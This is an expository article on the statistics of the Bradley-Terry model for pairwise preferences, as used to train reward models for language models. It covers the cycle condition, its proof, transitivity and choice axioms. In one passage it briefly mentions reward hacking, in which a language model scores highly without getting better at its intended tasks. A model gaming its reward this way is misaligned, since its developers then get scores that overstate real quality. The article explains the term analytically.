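# When the Bradley-Terry model fits a conditional preference distribution

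## Pairwise preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each item a number, and the probability that one item beats another in a pairwise comparison depends only on their two numbers. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications in chess, college sports, wine tasting, the choice of fonts and the analysis of journal citations. Developers of language models use the Bradley-Terry model to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, on choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Training a reward model produces scores even when the choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, so it matters which patterns of preference fit it.

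### From one record to a preference probability

Each record in a pairwise preference dataset comes from a single judgement, in which a person or an AI system reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks one. The record is a triplet (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected response. Annotators sometimes also mark how much better one response is, on a scale of several steps, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this way of training language models, developers most commonly keep only which response was preferred. The triplet also cannot represent a tie or identify the judge.

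Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat triplets as independent draws from a distribution P. Here P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a record has prompt x, with y as the chosen response and y′ as the rejected one. P mixes two things of different origin. One is the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair of responses comes up under each prompt, whichever of the two wins. It is proportional to

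P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y),

and whoever collects the data has a large say in it. The other is the conditional preference distribution, which holds the judges' answers:

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

The sign ≻ means "wins against". If no record compares a response with itself, P(x, y, y′) is the probability that x appears with the pair {y, y′}, times the probability that y then wins.

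The second formula conditions on the prompt and the unordered pair {y, y′}. Among the records comparing these two responses under this prompt, it gives the share in which y won. It does not condition on the judge or on which response the judge read first. If half of the judges always choose y, the other half always choose y′, and both halves see the pair equally often, the probability is 1/2, the same as if every judge chose either response with equal probability. If nobody compared the two responses, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the conditional preference distribution is undefined for that pair.

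*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reprints data from a taste test that illustrate both distributions. The test had four variants of one product and 372 comparisons in all, none of them between variants 3 and 4. Variants 1 and 2 were compared 140 times, and variant 2 won 112 times. This pair's estimated share of the comparison distribution is 140/372, or 0.38, and the estimated probability that variant 2 is preferred to variant 1 is 112/140, or 0.80. If the experimenters had served this pair ten times as often, its share would have risen, but the estimated preference probability would have stayed about the same.

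### Strengths and scores

The Bradley-Terry model restricts the conditional preference distribution. It assumes that every response to a prompt has a positive strength h(x, y), such that

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + h(x, y′)).

The odds of y over y′, meaning p / (1 − p), are then the ratio of the two strengths. Work on language models mostly uses the natural logarithm of the strength instead, the score r(x, y) = log h(x, y), which can be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by h(x, y) gives the second form of the model:

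p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the two scores are equal. Equivalently, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 − p)).

If three responses A, B and C to one prompt have strengths 1, 2 and 4, then B beats A with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, C beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, and C beats A with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5. Their scores, the natural logs of the strengths, are 0, 0.69 and 1.39. Only two free parameters determine the three probabilities. Once B beats A at odds of 2 to 1 and C beats B at odds of 2 to 1, C has to beat A at 4 to 1. If judges chose C over A nine times in ten and the other two probabilities stayed the same, no strengths would reproduce all three, because the log-odds around the loop from A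 to B to C and back to A would not sum to zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, while the model has n − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 parameters.

In the taste test, the fitted strengths of variants 1 to 4, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. They give a probability of 0.83 that variant 2 is preferred to variant 1, a little above the 0.80 in the data, because the same four strengths also have to fit the other pairs. Using one strength per variant also lets the model estimate a probability for variants 3 and 4, which nobody tasted together. The estimate is 0.62 in favour of variant 3, and it rests entirely on the assumption that one number per variant is enough.

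### Why scores of different prompts are not comparable

The model has n − 1 free parameters rather than n because adding a constant c to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each difference unchanged: (r + c) − (r′ + c) = r − r′. This multiplies every strength by the same factor, so strengths of 10, 20 and 40 give the same three probabilities as 1, 2 and 4. Statisticians fix the constant by convention. Fang and colleagues mention two common choices, making the scores sum to zero or setting the score of one chosen item to zero.

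Pukdee and colleagues state this freedom for a single constant added to every score. With triplets, the constant can differ between prompts without changing the probability of any record, because both responses in a record answer the same prompt. Suppose A, B and C from the example are three poems written for one prompt, with scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.39, and two answers to a question about tax have scores of 5 and 5.3. The tax answers score far above the poems, but subtracting 5 from both tax scores puts them below poem B, and the model fits the data exactly as well as before. A reward model still returns scores for both prompts on what looks like one scale, but the position of one prompt's scores relative to another's comes from the network's shared parameters and the course of its training, not from any comparison a judge made.

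Score differences between responses to the same prompt can be compared across prompts, because the logistic function fixes their unit. For any prompt, a difference of 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

For the same reason, a single score is not a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* at one point describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is of high quality. This is imprecise, because the formula in the same chapter gives a probability only for a pair. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers who need a calibrated confidence, for instance to decide whether an output is safe to release, have to add a separate calibration step that converts scores into probabilities.

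### The training loss and where developers use it

Fitting the model means choosing the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, the method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. For one triplet the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and training minimises its average over the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. In a typical reward model the scores come from a language model with one extra linear layer, which reads the network's internal state at the last token of the response and returns a single number.

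The loss is small when the chosen response already has the higher score and large when it has the lower one. With the strengths of the example, the loss is −log(4/5) = 0.22 for a record in which C beats A and −log(1/5) = 1.61 for a record in which A beats C. If C really wins four times in five, the average loss is 0.50. It would be 0.54 if the model gave C a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave C a probability of 0.5. Because the loss uses the logarithm, the average for a pair on its own is lowest when the model's probability equals the true preference probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that maximising the average probability of the recorded choices is a different objective. In this example, it would push the probability of C to 1.

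Meta trained Llama 2's reward models with a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss that subtracts a margin from the score difference, with a larger margin where the annotator had marked a stronger preference. With a margin inside the logistic function, the score difference alone no longer estimates the log-odds. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

As of 2026, Pukdee and colleagues still describe fitting a Bradley-Terry model as the dominant approach to learning from comparisons. In language model training, its main use is in reward models. Direct preference optimization, a 2023 method, needs no separate reward model and applies the same loss to a score computed from the language model's own probabilities. Fang and colleagues add a use in evaluation, where the items are whole language models and each comparison is between their responses to the same prompt.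 For tasks with checkable answers, developers can train reward models on single responses labeled correct or incorrect instead of on pairs.

### Origins

Zermelo (1929) used the Bradley-Terry formula before it had that name. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, he fitted it by maximum likelihood to estimate the strengths of chess players from tournaments in which some players meet more often than others. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928* (the title dates Zermelo's paper a year earlier), reports that the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years, and that the statisticians who revived it may not have known of Zermelo's work.

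In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a closely related model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He supposed that the impression an item makes on an observer varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. He assumed this variation was normally distributed, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a logistic distribution for the difference between two impressions. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

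Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952. Bradley traces his interest to sensory testing, where tasters tire less if they compare only a few samples at a time, and he says Zermelo was probably the first to find the formula. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same probabilities from the axiom that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what other options are available. Yellott (1977) reports in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Luce's 1959 book included a table showing how closely his axiom and Thurstone's normal model agree for pairs.

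### Existence, estimation and meaning

One can doubt the scores of a reward model on three separate grounds, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

Whether any scores can reproduce the judges' preferences depends on the preferences themselves, not on the amount of data. For example, no scores can reproduce preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Pukdee and colleagues call a conditional preference distribution representable when some score function reproduces it on every pair that occurs in the data. The scores must be finite, so a distribution is not representable if the same response always wins on one of those pairs.

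Even when the scores exist, the data may not determine them. Suppose responses A and B are compared only with each other, and likewise C and D. The constant for one pair is then independent of the constant for the other, just as it is between two prompts, so we can't infer from the records how A would fare against C. Bradley therefore asks for a connected design, in which every group of items has at least one direct comparison with the rest.

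The scores may not measure what one wants. If judges consistently favour longer answers, scores that describe their preferences may well exist, and ample data may determine them, but a high score will then partly reflect length. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a reward model as a proxy that developers train from comparisons, not as an absolute measure. Pukdee and colleagues separate this problem from the question they study, and they mention reward hacking, in which a language model reaches high scores without getting better at its intended tasks. Reward hacking is still possible when the scores fit the compared pairs perfectly.

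## The exact condition on preference probabilities

We can determine from the preference probabilities, without fitting a model, whether any finite scores reproduce them. Each comparison uses scores from only one prompt, so we can check each prompt separately, and a dataset is representable when every prompt in it passes. We therefore fix the prompt x in most of what follows and omit it from the notation.

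For one prompt, the comparison graph has a node for each response and an edge between any two responses that judges compared. Each edge carries ℓ(y, y′), the log-odds of y over y′. Swapping the two responses changes the sign, so ℓ(y′, y) = −ℓ(y, y′). Finite Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Every compared pair has a preference probability strictly between 0 and 1.
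2. Around every closed loop of compared responses, from y₁ to y₂ and on to yₖ and back to y₁, the log-odds sum to zero: ℓ(y₁, y₂) + ℓ(y₂, y₃) + … + ℓ(yₖ, y₁) = 0.

The second is the cycle condition. In a tournament that meets it, a run of results in which each competitor in a loop beats the next is exactly as likely as the run in which each loses to the next. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, call such a tournament "arbitrage free", after currency markets in which nobody can profit by exchanging currencies in a circle, because a bettor has no reason to prefer one direction around the loop to the other.

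### Proof

Suppose first that finite scores exist. The logistic function never reaches 0 or 1, so every compared pair has a probability strictly between them. The log-odds on an edge equal the difference between its two scores, and around a loop these differences cancel:

(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) + (r(y₂) − r(y₃)) + … + (r(yₖ) − r(y₁)) = 0.

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

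To prove the other direction, suppose that both conditions hold and that the graph is connected, meaning that a path of compared pairs links any two responses. We choose a spanning tree, a set of edges that links all the responses and contains no loop. We pick one response as the root and give it a score of 0. Every other response y has exactly one path to the root in the tree. Let r(y) be the sum, along that path, of the log-odds that each response is preferred to the next. If a tree edge joins two responses, their paths to the root differ only by that edge, so the difference between their scores equals its log-odds.

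This leaves the compared pairs outside the tree. For such a pair, y and z, walk from y straight to z, then from z through the tree to the root, and then through the tree back to y. The first step contributes ℓ(y, z) and the stretch to the root contributes r(z). The way back contributes −r(y), because it follows y's path in reverse. If the two tree paths share a stretch, the walk covers it once in each direction and its log-odds cancel, so the total is the sum around a loop. By the cycle condition,

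ℓ(y, z) + r(z) − r(y) = 0,

and hence ℓ(y, z) = r(y) − r(z). The scores reproduce this pair too, which completes the proof.

Strang and colleagues give this proof for a connected graph. If the graph is disconnected, the same construction works in each connected piece, with its own root. Within a piece, the tree determines every score difference, so the scores are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them.

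Suppose we add a fourth poem, D, to the poems A, B and C, and judges prefer B to A at odds of 2 to 1, C to A at 4 to 1 and D to C at 3 to 1. These three pairs form a tree, and with A as the root they give A, B, C and D strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 12. If the judges also compare C with B and D with B, the Bradley-Terry model fits only if they prefer C to B at odds of 4/2, or 2 to 1, and D to B at odds of 12/2, or 6 to 1.

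If the judges prefer D to B at only 3 to 1, no scores fit. The misfit belongs to the whole loop rather than to the pair D and B, because a different spanning tree could include that pair and leave out D and C, and the misfit would then appear between D and C. Georgakopoulos and Tyros (2016) make the same observation about triangles in *The Bradley-Terry condition is L_1-testable*, where changing any one of the three probabilities by the right amount restores the balance.

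The construction also gives the size of the error when the condition fails. Scores read off a tree match the true log-odds on the tree's own edges. On every other edge, they are off by exactly the sum of the log-odds around the loop that the edge closes, so small violations cause limited errors. Georgakopoulos and Tyros prove a version of this for the case in which judges compared all pairs. If the odds around every triangle through one chosen response multiply to within a factor of 1 + ε of 1, the strengths read off from that response give every preference probability to within the same factor.

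### Proposition 4.2 and the older forms

Pukdee and colleagues state the condition in terms of the probabilities of records. Their Proposition 4.2 holds that a conditional preference distribution is representable if and only if some strictly positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every prompt and every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds of y over y′, because how often the pair comes up affects the top and the bottom equally and cancels.

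The factorization and the cycle condition are equivalent. If h exists, the ratios h(y₁)/h(y₂), h(y₂)/h(y₃) and so on multiply to 1 around any loop, so their logarithms sum to zero. If the cycle condition holds and no probability is 0 or 1, the spanning tree yields scores r, and h = exp(r) is the function required in Proposition 4.2. On its own, the proposition is close to a restatement of the model, and its proof takes only a few lines. It shows that the comparison distribution matters only through which pairs occur. But it gives no way to find h or rule it out, and Pukdee and colleagues remark that the ratio seems hard to verify in practice. The cycle condition can be checked by computing a finite number of sums, without searching for h.

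For three responses, the cycle condition is much older than its use with language models. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to Good, who in 1955 required the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Luce and Suppes wrote it in 1965 as the product rule:

p(A ≻ B) · p(B ≻ C) · p(C ≻ A) = p(A ≻ C) · p(C ≻ B) · p(B ≻ A).

With strengths of 1, 2 and 4, both sides equal 4/45, or 0.089. In the earlier variation, where judges choose C over A nine times in ten, the left side is 0.100 and the right side 0.044.

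Good argued for the rule from a weaker intuition, that if team j is more likely to beat k than to beat l, any other team i should be too. Hamilton and colleagues call multiplying odds perhaps the simplest way to guarantee this, but Thurstone's model also guarantees it. Good also assumes that each item has a strength and that the log-odds are a smooth function of two strengths, then shows that this function must be a difference. The spanning tree proof needs neither assumption and builds the scores from the probabilities.

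Hamilton and colleagues also report an argument by Jech (1983) about competitors who never meet. Suppose A and C can be compared only through their results against B. Jech's rule counts a win for A over C if A beats B and B beats C, a win for C if both results go the other way, and no result otherwise. The odds of A over C under this rule are exactly the product that Good required. Jech claimed to have found the one correct way of comparing records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues consider a little bold. His rule is for guessing an unseen result, and judges who compare A with C directly can still produce different odds.

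When some probabilities are 0 or 1, the product rule can hold even though the Bradley-Terry model does not fit. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and A always beats C. Both products are zero, so the rule holds, but no finite scores give a probability of 1. Georgakopoulos and Tyros allow probabilities of 0 and 1 when they define a tournament, but their proof that balanced triangles imply the Bradley-Terry model divides by these probabilities, so it needs the same exclusion as condition 1. Pukdee and colleagues also begin their proof with pairs in which each response sometimes wins. Their proposition still holds in the excluded cases, because a ratio containing a zero cannot equal a ratio of two positive numbers.

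Kolmogorov gave the product rule in 1936 as a criterion for reversibility in random walks. Here, the walk is over the responses to one prompt. At each step, the walker picks another response at random and moves there with the probability that it beats the current one. If the product rule holds, the walk is reversible, meaning that in the long run the walker makes each move as often as the opposite move. The share of time spent at each response is then proportional to its strength. If the rule fails, the walker goes around some loop more often in one direction than in the other.

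### How many constraints the condition imposes

A graph with many edges has a great many loops, but one doesn't have to check them all. A spanning tree on m responses has m − 1 edges, and each compared pair outside the tree closes exactly one loop with it. If the sums around these loops are zero, the proof above goes through, and every other loop sums to zero as well. None of these checks is redundant, because each involves a pair that appears in none of the others. With e compared pairs and c unconnected pieces, the trees together use m − c edges, so the number of independent constraints is

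e − m + c.

Bradley's taste test had four variants and five compared pairs in one connected piece, so two constraints apply. If judges compared all m responses with each other, e is m(m − 1)/2 and c is 1, and the count becomes

(m − 1)(m − 2)/2.

That is one constraint for three responses, three for four, and 36 for ten. For ten items, Fang and colleagues count 45 preference probabilities and nine free parameters, which leaves the 36 constraints. The ratio of constraints to probabilities is (m − 2)/m, which rises from a third with three responses to four fifths with ten. The condition can therefore fail in more ways when there are more comparisons per prompt. Similarly, Strang and colleagues show that when competitors' traits are random draws from one distribution, the tournament is more cyclic on average if more pairs can compete.

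If judges compared every pair of responses, it is enough to check triangles. Georgakopoulos and Tyros show that one can pick any single response and check only the triangles that contain it. For ten responses, that is 36 of the 120 triangles, the same as the number of independent constraints.

When some pairs are never compared, the Bradley-Terry model can fail even if every triangle is consistent. Strang and colleagues give the example of four competitors in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 0.99, while A never meets C and B never meets D. The comparison graph has no triangles, so checking triangles reveals no inconsistency. But each step has log-odds of 4.6, so the loop sums to 18.4 instead of the required zero. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) splits any set of pairwise comparisons into a part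 that scores explain, a part that is inconsistent around triangles, and a part that is consistent on every triangle but inconsistent around longer loops. The last part is zero when the data contain every pair.

When a prompt has very many responses and every pair has been compared, a small random sample of triangles can reveal a gross failure. Suppose the preference probabilities would have to change by at least 0.1 per pair on average for any scores to fit them. Georgakopoulos and Tyros prove that at least a tenth of all triangles are then out of balance. By their formula, checking 11 random triangles has a probability of at least 2/3 of finding one that is out of balance, however many responses there are. Their result assumes access to the exact probabilities. When the probabilities are estimated from records, chance puts almost every triangle slightly out of balance, so a statistical test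 is needed.

### One pair per prompt

If a preference dataset contains only one pair of responses per prompt, each prompt's comparison graph is a single edge between two nodes, and the number of constraints is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The graph has no cycles, so any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 satisfy the cycle condition. For example, if judges prefer one response to the other 70% of the time, scores of log(7/3) ≈ 0.85 for the preferred response and 0 for the other fit the pair. The scores for every other prompt can be set in the same way from that prompt's own probabilities.

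The same holds whenever the compared pairs form a tree, for example when judges compare each new response only with one reference response. Georgakopoulos and Tyros prove that any preferences on a spanning tree extend to a Bradley-Terry model for all the pairs. Nobody compared the pairs outside the tree, so the data cannot test the model's predictions for them.

With one pair per prompt, a table with a separate score for each prompt and response could therefore match every preference probability exactly, even if the judges' preferences are cyclic. Fang and colleagues describe a reward model as one function with shared parameters that scores every combination of prompt and response, which lets it predict preferences for combinations it has never seen. Only this sharing across prompts restricts what the model can fit.

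Such a restriction can bring loops back. Suppose three prompts ask the same question in different words. Judges prefer A to B under the first wording, B to C under the second, and C to A under the third, each time with probability 2/3. Each prompt has only one pair, so there is no loop and Bradley-Terry scores exist for each prompt. But a network that treats the three wordings as the same question gives each response nearly the same score under all of them. Its three score differences then sum to nearly zero, while the judges' log-odds sum to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. The network can fit the judges' preferences only by scoring the same response differently under different wordings, and how readily it does so depends on its architecture and training.

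An exact fit to such a dataset is also weak evidence that the reward model will match the judges' preferences in later use. A trained reward model can score many responses to one new prompt, and the preferences it predicts among them satisfy the cycle condition by construction. Fitting the dataset does not test whether the judges' own preferences among those responses would also satisfy it.

### Consistent rankings that still fail

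Cycles like those of rock-paper-scissors rule out the Bradley-Terry model, but their absence is far from enough for it to fit.

Weak stochastic transitivity excludes only cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the probability that A beats C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. Additive models are a still narrower class. They give each response a score r, and the probability that y is preferred to y′ is F(r(y) − r(y′)) for some curve F. The curve rises steadily from 0 to 1 and is symmetric, so that F(0) = 1/2. Bradley-Terry is the additive model whose curve is the logistic function, and Thurstone's model uses the normal curve.

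Fang and colleagues note that additive models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, neither score difference is negative. The difference between A and C is the sum of the two, so it is at least as large as either. Since the win probability rises with the score difference, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

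In the table below, three responses satisfy more of these conditions from one row to the next.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Additive with some curve | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no | no | no | no |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.692 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

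The second row is an example from Strang and colleagues. Everyone would rank A first, B second and C third. But the Bradley-Terry model requires odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, for A over C, and the actual odds are barely better than even.

The third row fails because A's advantage over B has to increase its advantage over C, and here it doesn't. That example only just satisfies strong transitivity, but with four responses an example can satisfy it by a margin and still fail. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, C with 0.75 and D with 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and D with 0.8, and C beats D with 0.6. Strong transitivity holds, by a wide margin in most of the triples. In an additive model, A's lead over B would have to exceed C's lead over D, because 0.7 is larger than 0.6. Adding B's lead over C to both sides gives A a larger lead over C than B has over D, but A beats C less often than B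 beats D. No additive model can therefore fit these probabilities, whatever curve it uses to convert leads into probabilities.

In the fourth row, the odds of A over B and of B over C are each 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C must then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 2.25/3.25 = 0.692, but the judges' odds are 9 to 1. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are 0.41, 0.41 and −2.20, which sum to −1.39 rather than 0. These preferences contain no cycle and satisfy strong transitivity, so checking only whether the judges' majority choices form a consistent ranking would not reveal the failure. A different curve from score difference to probability, rising to 0.6 at a difference of 1 and to 0.9 at a difference of 2, would fit them exactly. A Bradley-Terry reward model can still score the three responses in the right order, but the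 differences between its scores cannot reproduce how strongly the judges prefer one response to another.

Papers define transitivity differently, which can hide this. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) calls the Bradley-Terry assumption "linear transitivity" and defines intransitivity as any departure from it, so preferences like those in the fourth row count as intransitive under its definition. Strang and colleagues call preferences "perfectly transitive" only if they satisfy the cycle condition, and plain "transitive" if they merely allow a ranking.

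The baseball paper measures the departure in log-odds instead of probabilities, for a reason that applies to any check of the condition. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.599 raises the odds from 1 to about 1.5, a change of 0.40 in log-odds. Raising it by the same 0.099 from 0.9 to 0.999 raises the odds from 9 to 999, a change of 4.7 in log-odds. A small gap between a predicted and an observed probability can therefore be a large violation when the preference is nearly unanimous.

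### Thurstone's normal curve

The spanning tree proof also works for any additive model with a known curve F if we replace the log-odds on each edge with the score difference at which F gives the observed probability. Scores then exist if and only if these differences sum to zero around every loop. The number of constraints is the same for every curve, but the probabilities that satisfy them depend on F.

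In Thurstone's model, the value on each edge is the point at which the cumulative normal curve reaches the preference probability. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, that point is 0.842 for both pairs. The two values add up to 1.683, where the curve reaches 0.954, so A beats C with probability 0.954. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply to 4 × 4 = 16, so A beats C with probability 16/17, or 0.941.

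| A over B and B over C, each | A over C under Bradley-Terry | A over C under Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.954 |
| 0.95 | 0.9972 | 0.9995 |

The two models agree so closely because log-odds are nearly proportional to the corresponding normal quantiles for moderate preferences. The ratio between them is 1.60 at a probability of 0.6 and 1.65 at 0.8, so multiplying all scores by one factor removes most of the difference. The ratio rises to 1.79 at 0.95 and 1.98 at 0.99, so the models diverge where one response nearly always wins. In the last row of the table, C beats A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 2,000 under Thurstone.

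Telling the two models apart takes a lot of data. Even if the two probabilities of 0.8 were known exactly, it would take well over a thousand comparisons of A with C for the gap between 0.941 and 0.954 to reach two standard errors. With 0.6 in place of 0.8, it would take several hundred thousand. By contrast, the probability of 0.9 in the fourth row of the earlier table is far from both models' values, 0.692 and 0.694.

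Judges who followed Thurstone's model exactly would thus violate the cycle condition on most loops, by amounts detectable in few datasets. If they prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8 and A to C with probability 0.954, the log-odds around the loop A, B, C, A sum to −0.26 instead of 0. For most purposes, the size of a violation matters more than its existence, since hardly any real preferences will satisfy the condition exactly.

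If the comparison graph has no loops, even unlimited data cannot distinguish the Bradley-Terry model from the Thurstone model. For example, with one pair per prompt, a preference probability of 0.8 gives a score difference of 1.39 under Bradley-Terry and 0.84 under Thurstone, and both models match the judges' preference probabilities exactly.

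## Assumptions about how people choose that imply the condition

The cycle condition restricts preference probabilities but does not describe how a judge chooses. Psychologists and statisticians have proposed several accounts of choosing that imply it. For most of these accounts, judges who choose in some other way may also satisfy the condition, so a good fit of the Bradley-Terry model is weak evidence for any one account.

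### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom of 1959 covers choices from sets of any size. Let p_S(y) be the probability that a judge picks y from the set S. Under the axiom, the ratio p_S(y)/p_S(z) is the same for every set S that contains both y and z. Let T be the set of all responses to a prompt, and suppose the judge picks each of them from T with positive probability. For the pair {y, z}, the axiom then gives

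p(y ≻ z) / p(z ≻ y) = p_T(y) / p_T(z).

The two probabilities on the left add up to 1, so

p(y ≻ z) = p_T(y) / (p_T(y) + p_T(z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, where the strength of y is the probability of picking y from the full set. If a judge obeys the axiom and picks poems A, B and C from all three with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the judge's pairwise preferences are the same as in the earlier example, where the strengths are 1, 2 and 4.

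Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom holds on every set exactly when each option y has a single strength h(y), and the probability of choosing y from a set S, p_S(y), is h(y) divided by the total strength of the options in S. The axiom is sufficient but not necessary for the Bradley-Terry model to fit choices between pairs. For example, a judge with the same pairwise preferences might choose among three poems by comparing two randomly chosen poems and then comparing the winner with the third. This judge picks C with probability 0.593 and A with probability 0.126, so the odds of C over A are 4.7 to 1 when all three poems are available, but 4 to 1 when the judge sees only A and C. This change in the odds violates the axiom, even though the Bradley-Terry model describes every pair exactly.

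Luce motivated the axiom with a two-stage choice in which the judge narrows T to a smaller set S and then picks y from S. He argued that in a simple decision the probability of reaching y this way should not depend on which S the judge went through. If S is all of T, this probability is p_T(y), so it must be p_T(y) for every S, and the axiom follows. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce expected the intermediate grouping to matter in complex choices. Choosing the best of ten long answers is probably complex in this sense, since an annotator might first set aside every answer with a factual error. An annotator who sees only two responses has nothing to narrow down, so pairwise data cannot test the axiom on larger sets.

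If annotators rank several responses, one can apply the axiom to their choice of the best response, then to their choice of the best remaining response, and so on. Fang and colleagues describe the resulting Plackett-Luce model, whose pairwise probabilities again follow Bradley-Terry. They also note that critics consider the axiom too restrictive, because near-duplicate options can lead people to violate it.

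### Scores plus random noise

Thurstone's account of varying impressions leads to the Bradley-Terry model if the variation follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. Suppose the impression of response y is U(y) = r(y) + ε(y), where the errors ε are independent and all follow the standard Gumbel distribution. This distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail towards high values. With h = exp(r), the probability that the impression of y is at most u is

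exp(−h(y) e^(−u)).

Response y wins if the impression of z falls below that of y. We therefore multiply the density of U(y) at each u by the probability that U(z) is below u, and integrate:

p(y ≻ z) = ∫ h(y) e^(−u) exp(−(h(y) + h(z)) e^(−u)) du = h(y) / (h(y) + h(z)).

The integral equals h(y)/(h(y) + h(z)) because the integrand is that ratio times the Gumbel density for an item of strength h(y) + h(z), and a density integrates to 1. Equivalently, the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution.

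Hamilton and colleagues report an argument by Thompson and Singh (1967) that makes the choice of the Gumbel distribution less arbitrary. Thompson and Singh assumed that an impression results from many small stimuli. If the judge averages the stimuli, the impression is approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If the judge goes by the strongest stimulus, the impression follows the Gumbel distribution for many common distributions of the stimuli, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

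When strengths are whole numbers, we can show this without an integral. Suppose a reader forms four impressions of poem C and one of poem A, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and prefers the poem that gave the best impression. Each of the five impressions is equally likely to be the best, so the reader prefers C with probability 4/5, whatever the distribution.

Noise distributions other than the Gumbel also give the pairwise formula. If the reader judges each text by its worst flaw instead of its best feature, the noise follows a mirror-image Gumbel distribution, with the longer tail towards low values. Swapping the signs of both errors leaves the distribution of their difference unchanged, so the pairwise probabilities are the same. Yellott proved that still other noise distributions, which he could specify only through their characteristic functions (their Fourier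 transforms), reproduce Bradley-Terry on pairs. They can do so because a pairwise choice depends only on the difference between the two errors. The characteristic function of that difference depends on the magnitude of the error's own characteristic function but not on its phase, so different error distributions can give the same distribution of differences.

Yellott showed that with three options, only Gumbel noise agrees with Luce's axiom. The table below gives the probabilities that judges with identical pairwise preferences pick each poem from all three.

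| How the judge picks one of three | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score with Gumbel noise (Luce's axiom) | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| Knockout of pairwise comparisons | 0.126 | 0.281 | 0.593 |
| Highest score with mirror-image Gumbel noise | 0.105 | 0.286 | 0.610 |

Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from invariance under uniform expansion, an assumption weaker than Luce's axiom. This assumption requires the choice probabilities to stay the same when every option in the set is replicated the same number of times.

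### Noise that differs between responses or pairs

The derivation needs all errors to have the same shape and scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that gives each response its own distribution of quality scores, and shows that Bradley-Terry is the special case where these are Gumbel distributions with a fixed shape. If the shapes can differ, independent errors do not even guarantee a consistent ranking. Suppose readers perceive the quality of response A as 2, 4 or 9, that of B as 1, 6 or 8, and that of C as 3, 5 or 7, each value with probability 1/3. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, although all three have an average quality of 5.

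The scale of the noise can also depend on the pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write the model with a scale b:

p(y ≻ z) = σ((r(y) − r(z)) / b).

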